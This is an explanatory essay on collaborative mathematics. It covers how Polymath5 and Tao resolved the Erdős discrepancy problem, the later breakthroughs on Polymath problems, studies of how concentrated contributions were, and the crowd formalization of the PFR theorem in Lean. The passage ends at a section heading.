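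Some infinite sequences come close to being counterexamples. In one of them, the term in position n depends on the number left after dividing out every factor of 3 from n. The term is +1 if that number leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and −1 if it leaves remainder 2. The first n terms add up to the number of 1s in n written in base 3, so the total first reaches 13 at n = 797,161. Random signs would typically give a total of several hundred by then. The sequence is also completely multiplicative, which means that the term in position mn is always the product of the terms in positions m and n. Taking every d-th term therefore either leaves the sequence unchanged or reverses all its signs, so the totals have the same size for every step d.

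### What Polymath5 found, and where it stopped

Gowers listed nine possible projects in 2009, according to the polymath planning blog. Readers voted in polls, and his post on the discrepancy problem attracted nearly 150 comments. According to the seminar notes *Erdős Discrepancy Problem* (2022), he wrote an "emergency post" on 6 January 2010 because the discussion had become unwieldy. Several dozen people took part in the project that followed.

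In their computer experiments, the longest sequences of discrepancy 2 had patterns like those of multiplicative sequences, although the patterns broke down towards the end. This suggested that the hardest cases might be multiplicative, and Tao made the idea precise with a few lines of Fourier analysis. He showed that if any sequence of +1s and −1s has bounded discrepancy, there must also be a completely multiplicative sequence of complex numbers of size 1 whose running totals stay bounded on average. Proving that no such sequence exists would settle Erdős's problem.

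Gil Kalai proposed a version of the problem using remainders on division by a prime, hoping that a polynomial method would apply. Moses Charikar showed that finding suitable weights for an inequality between the squares of the sums and the squares of the individual terms would prove the conjecture. Participants computed the best weights for finite sequences and looked for a pattern. But cutting the sequence off distorted the weights, and the matrices in the computation had to be huge because very long sequences of low discrepancy exist. Tao's later proof implies that suitable weights exist but doesn't construct them.

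Polymath5 therefore had a much better question than the one it started with, but could not answer it. The multiplicative version belonged to a family of basic problems that number theorists had studied intensively with little success. Kalai (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem has been solved by Terence Tao*, writes that the project ran in 2010, had a few more posts in 2012 and did not reach a solution. Tao told Quanta Magazine that the problem had been like a smooth wrecking ball, an image he credited to Gowers. The project had found ways to approach the problem, but solving it still required a more powerful method.

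### How Tao finished the proof

The missing tool came from Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł in January 2015. They proved that, for a large class of multiplicative sequences, the average over almost any short stretch is close to the average over a long one. The short stretches must get longer further along the sequence, but they can grow as slowly as one likes. Earlier results for the Liouville function, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for those with an odd number, needed far longer stretches. Mathematicians had long thought that control over numbers so close together was out of reach.

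Tao began to work with them on applications. On 6 September he wrote a blog post about one application, to patterns of consecutive signs in the Liouville function, and compared the problem to a Sudoku puzzle. Three days later Uwe Stroinski commented that the discrepancy problem had a Sudoku flavour too, and asked whether the new methods might apply to it. The forced signs in the twelve-term example show the resemblance. Stroinski had a doctorate in mathematics, taught it in Reutlingen, Germany, and had taken part in Polymath5.

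Tao first answered no, because the methods seemed to him useful for building balanced sequences but not for proving that every sequence eventually fails to stay balanced. He then realized that he could prove Erdős's conjecture if he could control one complicated sum. By 11 September he had shown on his blog that Erdős's conjecture would follow from an unproved conjecture of Peter Elliott about multiplicative sequences. He soon proved a weaker, averaged version of Elliott's conjecture, which was enough. He posted the solution on 17 September, eight days after Stroinski's comment.

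*The Erdős discrepancy problem* (Tao, 2015) combines three ingredients. The first is the reduction from Polymath5, which turns a supposed counterexample into a multiplicative sequence with bounded totals. Nearby terms in such a sequence must be correlated. In the simplest case, every term is +1 or −1 and no running total is larger than C in size. Any H consecutive terms then add up to at most 2C in size, so the square of their sum is at most 4C². When this square is expanded, the terms multiplied by themselves contribute H. If H is much larger than 4C², the products of different terms must cancel nearly all of that H, which is possible only if the terms are correlated.

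His averaged version of Elliott's conjecture then shows that such correlations occur only in sequences that closely resemble a Dirichlet character, a repeating multiplicative pattern such as 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, …. The totals of these patterns stay bounded, but the patterns are not counterexamples because they contain zeros. The last step, which extends another Polymath5 argument, shows that filling in the zeros makes the totals unbounded, as in the base-3 example.

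The decisive idea was in the middle step. Tao's companion paper, *Logarithmically averaged Chowla and Elliott conjectures for two-point correlations* (2016), calls it an "entropy decrement argument", where entropy is a measure of randomness. In Quanta Magazine's simplified account, Tao works through the sequence in chunks. At each chunk, either he can force a large sum or the entropy falls by a definite amount. Entropy can't fall below zero, so eventually a chunk forces a large sum. The idea came to him while he waited for his son to finish a piano lesson.

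Accounts of the solution divide the credit differently. Scientific American's *Math Whiz Solves a Master's Riddle* introduces it as the work of "a single mathematician", although it also describes Polymath5 and Stroinski's comment. The American Mathematical Society's *That Time Terence Tao Won $500 From Paul Erdős* (2015) calls it a "marked victory" for the Polymath approach. Two of the three ingredients came out of the project, but Tao found the reduction while taking part and supplied the decisive idea afterwards.

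Stroinski's remark is a good example of what Gowers and Nielsen had hoped an open forum would do. He noticed a connection that Tao, a leading expert, had missed and at first rejected, and Tao thanks him for it in the paper. Tao knew both the project's reduction and the new methods, so nobody can tell how long he would have taken to see the connection without Stroinski. It is clearer that Polymath5 could not have finished in this way before 2015, however many people had joined, because it would first have had to prove something like Matomäki and Radziwiłł's theorem.

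### Hot spots, sunflowers and union-closed sets

Polymath7 took up the hot spots conjecture, which concerns a flat, perfectly insulated plate that starts with an uneven temperature. The conjecture is that, for suitable shapes, the hottest and coldest points usually end up on the edge as the temperature evens out. Mathematicians had proved this for right-angled and obtuse triangles but not for all acute ones. The proposal attracted 42 comments in its first nine days or so, and Tao made it an official project in June 2012. One plan was to check a finite set of triangles by computer and show that nearby triangles behave in the same way. This is difficult for triangles that are almost equilateral, because in an equilateral triangle two different heat patterns fade at the same rate.

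Chris Judge and Sugata Mondal announced a proof for all triangles in 2018. They imagined a triangle with a hot spot in its interior and gradually deformed it into a right triangle, which was known to have no interior hot spot. The hot spot would have to vanish along the way, and they showed that it could not. This approach avoided checking the triangles one region at a time.

Polymath10, which Kalai started in November 2015, worked on a conjecture about sunflowers. A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every two sets have the same elements in common, as {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} do. Sets also form a sunflower if no two of them share an element. Erdős and Richard Rado had proved that any family of more than k!·2^k sets, each with k elements, contains a sunflower of three sets. For k = 10, that is about 3.7 billion sets. They conjectured that c^k sets are enough for some constant c.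 In 2019 Ryan Alweiss, Shachar Lovett, Kewen Wu and Jiapeng Zhang reduced the number to roughly (log k)^k. This was the first major improvement in the form of the bound for decades, but it did not prove the conjecture.

Alweiss and his colleagues divided families of sets into two kinds. In some, many of the sets share a group of elements, so one can set those elements aside and look for a sunflower among the smaller sets that remain. In the rest, no group of elements appears in too many of the sets. They proved that if one chooses a fixed fraction of all the elements at random from a family of this second kind, the chosen elements very probably contain at least one whole set. If one instead splits the elements at random into three parts, each part will probably contain a whole set, and these three sets form a sunflower because they share no elements.

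Polymath11 began work on the union-closed sets conjecture in January 2016 and ended a year later without a proof. A family of sets is union-closed if combining any two of its sets always gives another set in the family. Péter Frankl conjectured in 1979 that some element must belong to at least half the sets in any such family, unless the family contains only the empty set. Nobody had proved this for any fixed share, even one far below half, until Justin Gilmer, a researcher at Google, proved it for 1% in November 2022.

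Gilmer's argument also uses entropy. Suppose that every element belongs to fewer than 1% of the sets, and choose two sets, A and B, independently at random, with every set equally likely. An element that is in A with probability p is in the union of A and B with probability 2p − p². For p = 1%, the probability rises to 1.99%, and the entropy of whether the element is included rises from 0.08 bits to 0.14. Gilmer showed that the union as a whole also has more entropy than A, even though the elements are not independent of one another. But the union is also a set in the family, and a random choice from the family has the most entropy when every set is equally likely, so the union cannot have more entropy than A. This contradiction means that some element must belong to at least 1% of the sets.

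The method works until 2p − p² equals 1 − p, which happens when p is about 38.2%. Several groups reached that figure within days of Gilmer's paper. They improved his bound as Polymath8 had improved the bound in Zhang's theorem, but without a common project.

Polymath6 was proposed but never became an active project on the scale of these three. It concerned Roth's theorem, the case of Szemerédi's theorem for progressions of three numbers, and aimed to find how large a share of the numbers up to N can avoid such progressions. Tom Sanders had nearly lowered the upper bound on this share to 1/log N, and Michael Bateman and Nets Katz had passed the equivalent barrier in a simpler setting. Gowers explained in his survey that good reasons had emerged to think that combining the two methods would require significant new ideas. He gave the problem a fair chance of being solved within ten years. Thomas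 Bloom and Olof Sisask passed the barrier in 2020, and Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka went much further in 2023.

Later progress on Rota's basis conjecture, the subject of Polymath12, has also been partial. A basis of an n-dimensional space is a set of n directions that together span the space. Gian-Carlo Rota conjectured that if n such bases form the rows of a square grid, one can always reorder the entries within each row so that every column is also a basis. In 2020 Alexey Pokrovskiy proved an approximate version, in which nearly all the columns are nearly complete.

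### Projects that got part of the way

Polymath4 investigated how fast a computer can find a prime of a given size without making random choices. Random choices make the task easy, because primes are common enough that a computer testing random numbers soon finds one. Without them, the best proven method takes roughly √N steps to find a prime near N. The polymath blog describes an approach whose parts were each faster than this, although the whole was not. Tao, Ernest Croot and Harald Helfgott eventually published a method that determines, in fewer than √N steps, whether the number of primes in an interval is odd or even. An odd count means the interval contains a prime, but an even count could be zero. In 2023, five computer scientists presented a fast method that still makes random choices but nearly always finds the same prime each time it runs, at least for infinitely many sizes.

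Polymath16 followed an individual's breakthrough on the question of how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Since 1950, mathematicians had known only that the answer was between four and seven. In April 2018 Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing and an amateur mathematician, described a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with four colours, which raised the lower bound to five. Polymath16 began within a week of his announcement, with the aim of simplifying his proof. Marijn Heule used software for solving logical puzzles to find a network with 553 points, and Jaan Parts later found one with 509. Parts also produced a proof that a person can check without a computer. None of this work raised the lower bound to six.

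Polymath13 did better with a question that looked open-ended. Intransitive dice are sets in which A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but C usually beats A. Participants asked whether, for random dice with very many sides, knowing that A beats B and B beats C makes it more likely that A beats C. In May 2017, a month after proposing the problem, Gowers called a first part of it "more or less solved" in a post title collected by TagTeam, a Harvard news aggregator. By July he had sketched a proof that, for one way of choosing the dice, this information makes no difference in the limit as the number of sides grows.

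### Do crowds refine while individuals break through?

The table supports this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because its sixteen projects are not a fair sample of problems or of people. One to four people made the main advance on each of the discrepancy, hot spots, sunflower and union-closed sets problems after an open project had stalled. Zhang, Maynard and de Grey likewise provided the ideas that open projects later refined.

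Organizers tended to choose problems already famous for their difficulty. The number theorist Andrew Granville said that everyone in the subject had tried the discrepancy problem and failed. Polymath1 succeeded with a theorem that was already known to be true, and Gowers had a plan for proving it. Polymath5 had neither advantage, so the projects' different outcomes may reflect the problems more than how people worked on them.

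The individuals who failed also outnumber those who succeeded, but they left less of a record because most private attempts go unpublished, while a project's failure is public. Mathematicians had been trying to prove Frankl's conjecture for 43 years when Gilmer published, and Polymath11 accounts for only one of those years.

Suppose that an expert who works seriously on one of these problems for about a year has a 1 in 500 chance of solving it. That figure is invented, but it is not obviously too low. Forty such experts working separately would have about an 8% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.998^40). If they tried five such problems, they would have about a 67% chance of solving none. Five failed projects would therefore not show that a crowd does worse than the same people working alone, but they would be evidence against a large benefit from working together, such as the jump from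 10% to 42% that Lorge and Solomon's model gives when a problem splits evenly into two stages.

Newer tools explain only some of the later successes. Tao depended on a theorem from 2015, but Gilmer relied on standard facts about entropy that mathematicians had known for decades, and any participant in Polymath11 could have used them in 2016. The sunflower proof also needed little specialized machinery. These two cases are better evidence than Polymath5 that a group can have every tool it needs and still lack the idea. But they do not show that individuals are better at finding such ideas, because many other individuals had the same tools and also missed the ideas.

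An individual's work cannot always be separated from the group's. Tao had taken part in Polymath5, used two of its arguments and got the crucial hint from another of its participants. Gowers said afterwards that Polymath projects "often provoke me to have thoughts I wouldn't have had otherwise", even when he could not trace how. These effects made Polymath5 useful even though it did not find a solution, but in this case the person who benefited most was already one of the strongest mathematicians in the world.

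## How much of the work came from a few contributors?

Several researchers have counted posts, a method that includes everyone who took part, even people who commented only once. Histories of single projects tend to focus instead on well-known mathematicians such as Gowers and Tao.

### Who wrote the posts

*A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021; revised journal version, 2022) has the widest count. It covers 9,382 posts from Polymath1, 4, 5, 8 and 15, chosen because each project had led to a peer-reviewed publication. In four of the five projects, the most active 10% of participants wrote about 80% of the posts. In Polymath4, it took the most active 20% to reach that share. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these percentages, so they are approximate.

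| Project | Period | Participants | Posts | Posts per person, most active tenth | Posts per person, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Feb–July 2009 | 118 | 1,867 | 130 | 4 |
| Polymath4 | July 2009–July 2010 | 63 | 545 | 35 (most active fifth) | 2 |
| Polymath5 | Dec 2009–Sept 2012 | 107 | 2,586 | 190 | 5 |
| Polymath8 | June 2013–Aug 2014 | 199 | 3,363 | 140 | 4 |
| Polymath15 | Jan 2018–Apr 2019 | 57 | 1,021 | 140 | 4 |

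A tenth of the participants in these projects is 6 to 20 people. The sample excludes projects that participants soon abandoned, so it cannot show whether work was more or less concentrated in those.

Gargiulo and colleagues also sorted participants into tiers by ordering them from least to most active and plotting the running share of posts against the running share of people. The slope at the top end of this curve is m, the number of posts by the busiest person divided by the average. A straight line with that slope, drawn down from the end of the curve, meets the horizontal axis at 1 − 1/m. Everyone beyond that point, the most active 1/m of the participants, belongs to the top tier. Repeating the calculation without them gives the next tier, and so on. The top tier always contained less than 10% of the participants, so the busiest person in every project wrote more than ten times the average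 number of posts, which in Polymath1 means at least 159.

Counts for the same project differ, mainly because people stop counting at different dates or include different pages. Martin and Pease give 800 comments for Polymath1 at the end of its first discussion. *An analysis of polymath 1*, on a personal website, gives 133 contributors and over 1,270 comments in 112 days, which is more people than Gargiulo and colleagues found but fewer posts. These differences affect percentages. The 23 people whom Nielsen counted as having made notable mathematical contributions are about a fifth of the 118 participants in the table, but they would be most of the 27 commenters whom Rehmeyer reported. The number of core contributors is a safer figure than their share, and it was two dozen at most on any of these counts.

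The most active participants also replied mainly to one another. Gargiulo and colleagues compared the real replies with 100 simulated networks in which people were about as active as in reality but replied at random. Both the most active participants and the occasional contributors replied to people like themselves more often than in the simulations. The researchers found the same pattern when they linked people who had posted on the same topic at about the same time, and they compare it with the way people of similar status associate on social networks. Timing could explain some of the pattern, because the simulations did not preserve dates, and people who visited during the same busy week had a better chance of replying to each other than to someone who came a year later.

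### Research problems and Olympiad problems

Work in online communities is usually concentrated, so the figures for Polymath do not by themselves show that hard mathematics depends on a few people. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) therefore compares Polymath with the mini-Polymaths, which tackled easier problems in the same way. Tao started them soon after Polymath1, using problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The first used Problem 6 from the 2009 contest, for which the Polymath wiki lists five proofs. Both kinds of project involved dozens of people and difficult mathematics, but participants in a mini-Polymath knew that their problem had a solution that did not need advanced knowledge.

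The third session was on a different scale. Martin and Pease report that 27 people solved the problem in 74 minutes with 174 comments, an average of about six each. The problem starts with a finite set of points, no three of which lie on a straight line. A line through one point turns clockwise around it until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues for ever. The task is to show that some choice of starting point and line makes every point the pivot infinitely often.

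The solution depends on one observation. Suppose the number of points is odd, and the line starts through just one of them, with half of the others on each side. Whenever the pivot changes, the old pivot ends up on the side that the new one has just left, so the split remains even. After half a turn, the line is therefore back where it started with its two sides swapped. Every other point has changed sides, which it can do only by becoming the pivot. The same thing happens in every later half-turn. (An even number of points needs a small adjustment.)

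Kloumann and colleagues found that activity was substantially more concentrated in the research projects than in the mini-Polymaths, as one would expect if fewer people can contribute as problems get harder. However, the research projects also lasted for months, and length alone can make activity look more concentrated. Suppose ten regulars and ten visitors each write six posts a week, and ten new visitors replace the old ones every week. After one week, everybody has contributed equally. After ten weeks, the ten regulars and the 100 visitors have written 600 posts per group, so 9% of the participants have written half the posts, even though the regulars are no more able than the visitors and no busier in any given week.

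A better comparison would cover equal periods of the research projects and the mini-Polymaths. Kloumann and colleagues also warn that the research projects' rules encouraged rapid, small posts, whereas mathematicians typically think alone for long periods. Those rules may have favoured people who could follow a blog all day.

### Do more participants make everyone more productive?

Even if core contributors write most of the posts, occasional contributors may help them write more. To test this, Gargiulo and colleagues counted the people who posted each day and the posts they wrote, then smoothed both series over seven days. Across the five projects, they found that

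posts grew roughly as (participants)^1.46.

When the number of participants doubled, the number of posts rose by a factor of 2^1.46, or about 2.75, so the average participant wrote about 38% more. The exponent ranged from 1.22 in Polymath4 to 1.65 in Polymath8, which means that posts rose by a factor of 2.3 to 3.1 when participants doubled. The most active people also posted more on days when more occasional contributors were present, and Gargiulo and colleagues conclude that occasional contributors make the most active ones more productive.

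This could well happen, since a newcomer's question may prompt an expert to explain something and notice a gap. But the cause could also run the other way, since when a core contributor announces progress, the core gets busy working out the consequences and the news attracts visitors. Comparing numbers for the same days cannot show which came first.

The pattern can appear even when nobody influences anybody else, because people count as participants only on days when they post. If 100 readers post independently and at random, and each averages half a post on a quiet day, about 39 of them will write a total of 50 posts. If a new result then raises the average to one and a half, about 78 of them will write 150 posts. The number of participants has doubled and the number of posts has tripled, although no reader responded to another. The exponent in this example is about 1.6, higher than the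 one in the study.

The result also concerns busy and quiet days within a project, so it does not show what would happen if a project recruited twice as many people. In the table, the average number of posts per person has no clear relation to a project's size. Polymath15 had 57 participants and Polymath8 had 199, but both averaged 17 or 18 posts per person.

More posts do not necessarily mean more progress, either. Three-quarters of the comments in the third mini-Polymath were not part of developing the final proof. Gargiulo and colleagues also tracked how quickly new mathematical terms entered the discussions. At first the number of different terms grew almost in proportion to the total number used, but later it grew only as the total to the power 0.4, so doubling the total added only about a third to the number of different terms. This slower growth may just mean that people were concentrating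 on one approach, but it shows that the number of posts is a poor measure of new ideas.

### Who introduced the new ideas?

Gargiulo and colleagues tried to measure ideas more directly. They compiled a dictionary of 25,035 mathematical terms, mostly from the titles of Wikipedia pages, and recorded which ones each post contained. The overlap between two posts is the number of terms they share divided by the number of distinct terms that appear in either post. If one post mentions primes, sieves and entropy and another mentions only primes and entropy, the overlap is two-thirds.

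A post counts as innovative if it has little overlap with what came before and a lot with what came after:

innovation = −(average overlap with later posts) × log(average overlap with earlier posts).

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the result positive. The researchers gave less weight to overlap with much older posts, so a post that revives an old topic can still count as new. They labelled the top quarter of posts in this ranking innovative, then checked whether each tier of participants had written more innovative posts than expected from its total number of posts.

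The answer varied between projects. Core contributors wrote more of the innovative posts than expected in Polymath1, 4 and 8. The next tier of contributors did so in Polymath15, and occasional contributors did so in Polymath5. Gargiulo and colleagues conclude that no rule determines in advance who the main innovators will be.

These results are rates, so they do not mean that occasional contributors supplied most of the new ideas in Polymath5. About 646 of its posts count as innovative because they rank in the top quarter. The less active nine-tenths of the participants wrote only about 517 posts in total. Even if half of those 517 were innovative, twice the expected rate, the most active tenth would still have written about 60% of the innovative posts.

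A measure based on shared vocabulary can also miss important steps. The observation that solves the windmill problem needs only words like "point", "line" and "side", which were in the discussion from the start, so the measure would probably not count it as new. A trick that participants invent and name themselves, such as the epsilon trick in Polymath8b, may not be in a dictionary taken from Wikipedia. Mistakes can score well if others spend a long time discussing them. In the third mini-Polymath, several people imagined the line as a half-line, like the sail of a windmill, and proposed invalid counterexamples. Later posts by the same author also count, so someone who introduces a topic and keeps writing about it can raise the score of their own first post.

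In Polymath5 the measure also covers too short a period. The last post in the data dates from September 2012, three years before Stroinski's comment prompted Tao to solve the problem. The data therefore omit the best evidence that a remark from a less prominent participant mattered.

Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, studied Polymath1 alone and took a more favourable view of the minor participants. They too found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, but also that almost all users contributed something highly influential. This second finding fits Gowers's hope that people with different knowledge would each supply a useful piece. The two findings are compatible. If each of the hundred or so less active people made one influential remark, that would be about a hundred remarks, whereas the core wrote about 1,500 posts and could have made many more.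 An influential remark also may not have been necessary, because somebody else might have made it a day later.

Cranshaw and Kittur found that leadership was important too. Post counts therefore probably understate what Gowers and Tao did, since a summary written to tell thirty people where to concentrate counts as one post. Kittur later told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that Polymath had been "a bit of a perfect storm", because it began when people were experimenting with new ways of working together online. That is a reason to be cautious about applying lessons from the first project to others.

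Another way to find the important posts is to ask the participants. Kloumann and colleagues took comments that participants had marked as highlights and tested whether a computer could pick them out. The computer did significantly better than chance and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. Features of the comment itself were more useful than the discussion before or after it. This gives further reason to doubt a measure that relies heavily on the words in later posts, although participants' choices of highlights may also favour famous names.

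Newer data may allow a better measure. *CrowdMath* (2026) is a dataset from a programme of the same name, which MIT PRIMES and the Art of Problem Solving launched in 2016 on the model of Polymath. Each year participants work on a few unsolved problems that the organizers expect to be approachable. The dataset's labels describe what a post did for a particular result, such as starting the discussion that led to the first proof, making progress towards that proof, completing it, or claiming a proof that had a serious error. Researchers could use these labels to count the people who supplied steps in accepted proofs, without counting popular mistakes as steps.

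### The many or the elite?

Researchers who study science have long debated a similar question. In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset stressed the importance of people without special qualifications in every field. The Ortega hypothesis, based on this view, holds that progress depends on the many people who each contribute a little, while the Newton hypothesis holds that a small elite is enough. *Who Writes Wikipedia?* (Chhabra and Iyengar, 2020) reports that most studies of scientific citations support the Newton hypothesis, but critics object that researchers are inconsistent about what they cite.

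Chhabra and Iyengar tested the hypotheses on the 100 most-edited Wikipedia articles, excluding lists. Together, these articles had nearly two million revisions. For each article, they defined the masses as the least active 90% of editors and the elite as the most active 1%. They then traced who had first added each piece of content.

| Share of an article's content | Least active 90% | Most active 1% |
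|---|---|---|
| Words in the final version | 41.9% | 32.5% |
| Proper nouns | 39.0% | 35.7% |
| Links to other articles | 35.2% | 37.5% |
| References | 42.5% | 27.8% |
| Images | 26.4% | 44.5% |

The masses as a group added more of the surviving words than the elite did, even though members of the masses typically made no more than four edits each. Per person, however, the elite added about 70 times as many surviving words. The elite also spent more of its effort on formatting and removing material. In the article on George W. Bush, the masses made 82% of the edits that software classified as damaging, but they also made 33% of the edits it classified as good-faith, only slightly less than the elite's 36%.

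Which hypothesis appears correct can depend on how contributions are measured. The editor who contributed the most surviving words to the Bush article had edited it only once, so counting edits would have ranked this person among the least important contributors. But Chhabra and Iyengar also cite an earlier study by Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues, which weighted words by how often people viewed them. By that measure, a small proportion of Wikipedia's editors supplied the vast majority of the value.

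In *How Does Knowledge Come By?* (2017), Chhabra and Iyengar argued that the success of sites such as Wikipedia refutes the Newton hypothesis. By 2020 they suggested more cautiously that the two hypotheses might both be partly true. This also seems the better reading of Polymath. A crowd can supply references, examples and results that no small group knows, such as the existing solution to the optimization problem in Polymath8. In Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, Gowers said that nonprofessionals, including a teacher and a priest, had made "genuinely useful" contributions to the later projects.

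Wikipedia is a poor model for a proof. Contributions to an article add up, since a correct date improves it even if the next paragraph is bad, but a proof with one missing step is not yet a proof, however many good examples and references surround it. Wikipedia therefore provides evidence about the parts of a problem that people can divide, but very little about whether a large group can supply a decisive idea.

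### Would a project have succeeded without its top five people?

A project's log cannot show how the work would have gone without a few main contributors, because it records only what happened when they took part. Deleting their posts does not solve the problem, because many of the remaining posts are replies to them, and other people might have filled the gaps.

Two cases hint at how replaceable people were. Polymath1 succeeded even though Bukh left early, and Tao was independently reaching conclusions similar to Maynard's. In both cases, though, the likely replacements were also strong mathematicians. Losing five such people at once could be much worse than losing one, because each could have substituted for the others. A project might also lose many minor participants if nobody wrote the summaries that helped them follow it.

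An experiment could in principle have several groups work separately on the same problem, some with leading mathematicians and some without. This would be easy to run in the mini-Polymath format, but a problem meant for school students is not a good test of whether exceptional researchers are necessary. An unsolved research problem would be a better test, but each group would need months, and no group could be allowed to see another's solution.

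Suppose that a project's top five people together have a 50% chance of finding the decisive idea. A hundred others might each have an independent 1% chance of finding it, or no chance at all. Without the top five, the project would have a 63% chance of finding the idea in the first case and no chance in the second. But if one of the five posts the idea first, the project's log can be the same in both cases.

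## What did crowds achieve in checking known proofs by computer?

A formalization project starts with a known proof, so its participants do not have to supply the decisive idea. They write out every step in a language that a proof assistant can check. On a panel in November 2014, Tao predicted that mathematicians might one day work with hundreds of other people and have computers check the results. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), this prediction met with more disbelief than anything else in the discussion. Nine years later he organized such a project, though with about 20 people.

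### How a statement becomes checked code

The project formalized a proof of the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture (PFR) that Tao had just found with Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. Katalin Marton proposed the conjecture, and Imre Ruzsa published it in 1999 with full credit to her, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Team of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023).

The proof concerns strings of 0s and 1s, added digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. For a set A of such strings, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. A + A is usually far larger than A, but the two are the same size if A is a subgroup, which here means a non-empty set that contains the sum of any two of its members. By the theorem, a set that comes close to this must be closely related to a subgroup. If A + A is at most K times as large as A, then fewer than 2K^12 shifted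 copies of some subgroup H, no larger than A, cover A. For K = 2 that is fewer than 8,192 copies, even if A has billions of members.

A late addition to the project shows how the process works. On 27 November 2023 Patrick Massot, who had written the blueprint software, asked on the project's chat forum whether any lemma was still unclaimed. Tao (2023) replied in that thread, *Outstanding tasks, version 4.0*, that all the main tasks were taken, but he suggested removing the theorem's condition that the group containing A be finite. He saw that this was possible because the finite set A generates a finite subgroup even when the larger group is infinite, and the original theorem applies to that subgroup.

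Massot claimed the task in the forum half an hour later, so that nobody else would duplicate his work. Tao added an entry to the blueprint in ordinary mathematical language and posted a first version of the statement in Lean. Such statements initially have the word "sorry" in place of a proof, so that Lean can still process the file. Massot finished a proof the next afternoon and submitted it as a pull request, a proposal to add code to the project's shared copy. Software runs Lean on such proposals, and the maintainers can merge the code if it passes.

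People could rely on the result without following Massot's proof, as long as Lean accepted the code and no "sorry" remained in anything it used. Tao called this "decoupling" in a social media post. Volunteers can prove a lemma without fully understanding the whole argument, mathematicians who understand it can write the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and Lean experts can improve the code without knowing the field. The early Polymath projects, by contrast, needed human moderators to review and combine contributions, according to *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later crowd that used Lean to answer new questions.

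The "sorry" device also means that many steps no longer have to be done in order. On 22 November Tao listed the final theorem as an available task, although most of the results it depended on were still unproven. Sébastien Gouëzel claimed it the next morning and finished it by 27 November, while other people were still working on the lemmas. They could work in parallel because the paper had already stated each lemma. Someone looking for a new proof usually cannot assign the tenth step before finishing the ninth, because the result of the ninth determines what the tenth should be.

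Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Nine minutes after Tao announced his version of the new theorem, Massot pointed out that it did not require A to be finite. Lean's library gives every infinite set a size of zero, so an infinite A would have met the condition on A + A, which becomes 0 ≤ K × 0. Massot had already written his own version, and the version in use two days later explicitly required A to be finite. Another reader noticed that the blueprint had A as a subset of A instead of a subset of the group.

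Participants find many mistakes of this kind during the work, because nobody can prove a false lemma, and a lemma that is true but too weak won't yield the next result. Floris van Doorn, a participant, explained in the same thread that definitions used only inside the proof need no separate check, because they are good enough if the final theorem follows from them. People do have to check the final theorem and every definition in its statement. For PFR this was easy, because the statement needed only one new definition and Tao soon wrote a version without it. In the earlier Liquid Tensor Experiment, participants wrote a folder of examples to show that their definitions had the expected properties.

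### Three weeks on PFR

Yaël Dillies had set up a skeleton of the blueprint by 15 November, and Tao (2023) wrote in *Blueprint is starting!* that he was spending almost all his time filling it with content from the paper. When somebody asked how volunteers should submit code, Tao answered that he didn't know enough about the software to have a preference. By 20 November the work looked about half done on the blueprint's graph, although Dillies warned that the many small lemmas about entropy inflated the early part.

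Tao allocated tasks by hand. His *New version of "outstanding tasks"* (2023), posted on 22 November, lists 22 of them with a comment on each. In some comments he explains which earlier results to combine, and in others he notes that a missing definition is holding up the work or that the task should be routine. Volunteers replied with the number of the task they wanted. Tao soon split one group of tasks into six smaller pieces that he thought might suit beginners, and said it felt strange to be racing to keep the blueprint and the list up to date without writing any code himself.

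Short tasks were also easy to pass on. Shreyas Srinivas, who called himself probably the greatest novice there, took one on for the evening and gave it back at bedtime, and Gouëzel then proved it. Kyle Miller finished a bound except for one identity, which Tao put back on the list and Mantas Baksys later proved. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who was planning a much larger project on Fermat's Last Theorem, found the lists very useful. Tao thought a project of that size would need software for claiming and returning tasks.

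Some volunteers still needed help from someone who knew the whole argument. Ben Eltschig got stuck on an inequality he thought the proof required. Tao asked where it came up, saw that the proof did not need it, and directed him to the right lemma.

By 27 November, volunteers outnumbered tasks. Tao then added examples and a version of the theorem that computer scientists use, for which he wrote a new blueprint section. *Outstanding tasks, version 5.0* (Tao, 2023) listed three proofs for this section on 29 November, and three different people had completed them by 3 December. In a post quoted in MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, Buzzard wrote that the team formalized the 33-page paper in three weeks, before the authors had submitted it to a journal.

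Tao's lists of 22, 27 and 29 November credit 17 people, including himself, with claiming or completing tasks. Nobody is listed for more than three proofs, counting shared and partial ones. This looks much more even than the distribution of posts in the early Polymath projects, but the tasks varied greatly in size, and the lists do not measure the time Tao spent preparing the tasks. In a post on 27 November, Tao (2023) wrote that the blueprint was as important as the formalization. He said he could write most of it in advance because the paper was fairly short and elementary, but that a larger project would need a significant group of people to write its blueprint.

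Progress was much slower after the main theorem. In May 2024, Tao opened a new phase to extend the result to other groups and divided it into 46 definitions, lemmas and theorems (*New PFR bounds, outstanding tasks V1*, 2024). When he restarted the phase that November, he counted about 46 items still to fill in (*Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0*, 2024), though this count may include a second goal, lowering the exponent in the theorem from 11 to 9. Six months later, Tao credited Gouëzel's "heroic efforts" with completing the second goal, but the extension was only about half done (*Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0*, 2025). The organizer and the method were the same as before. Perhaps an extension attracts fewer volunteers than a celebrated new theorem, or the arguments may have been harder. Dividing the work in a blueprint does not guarantee that enough volunteers will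 do it.

### Who did the work in the larger projects

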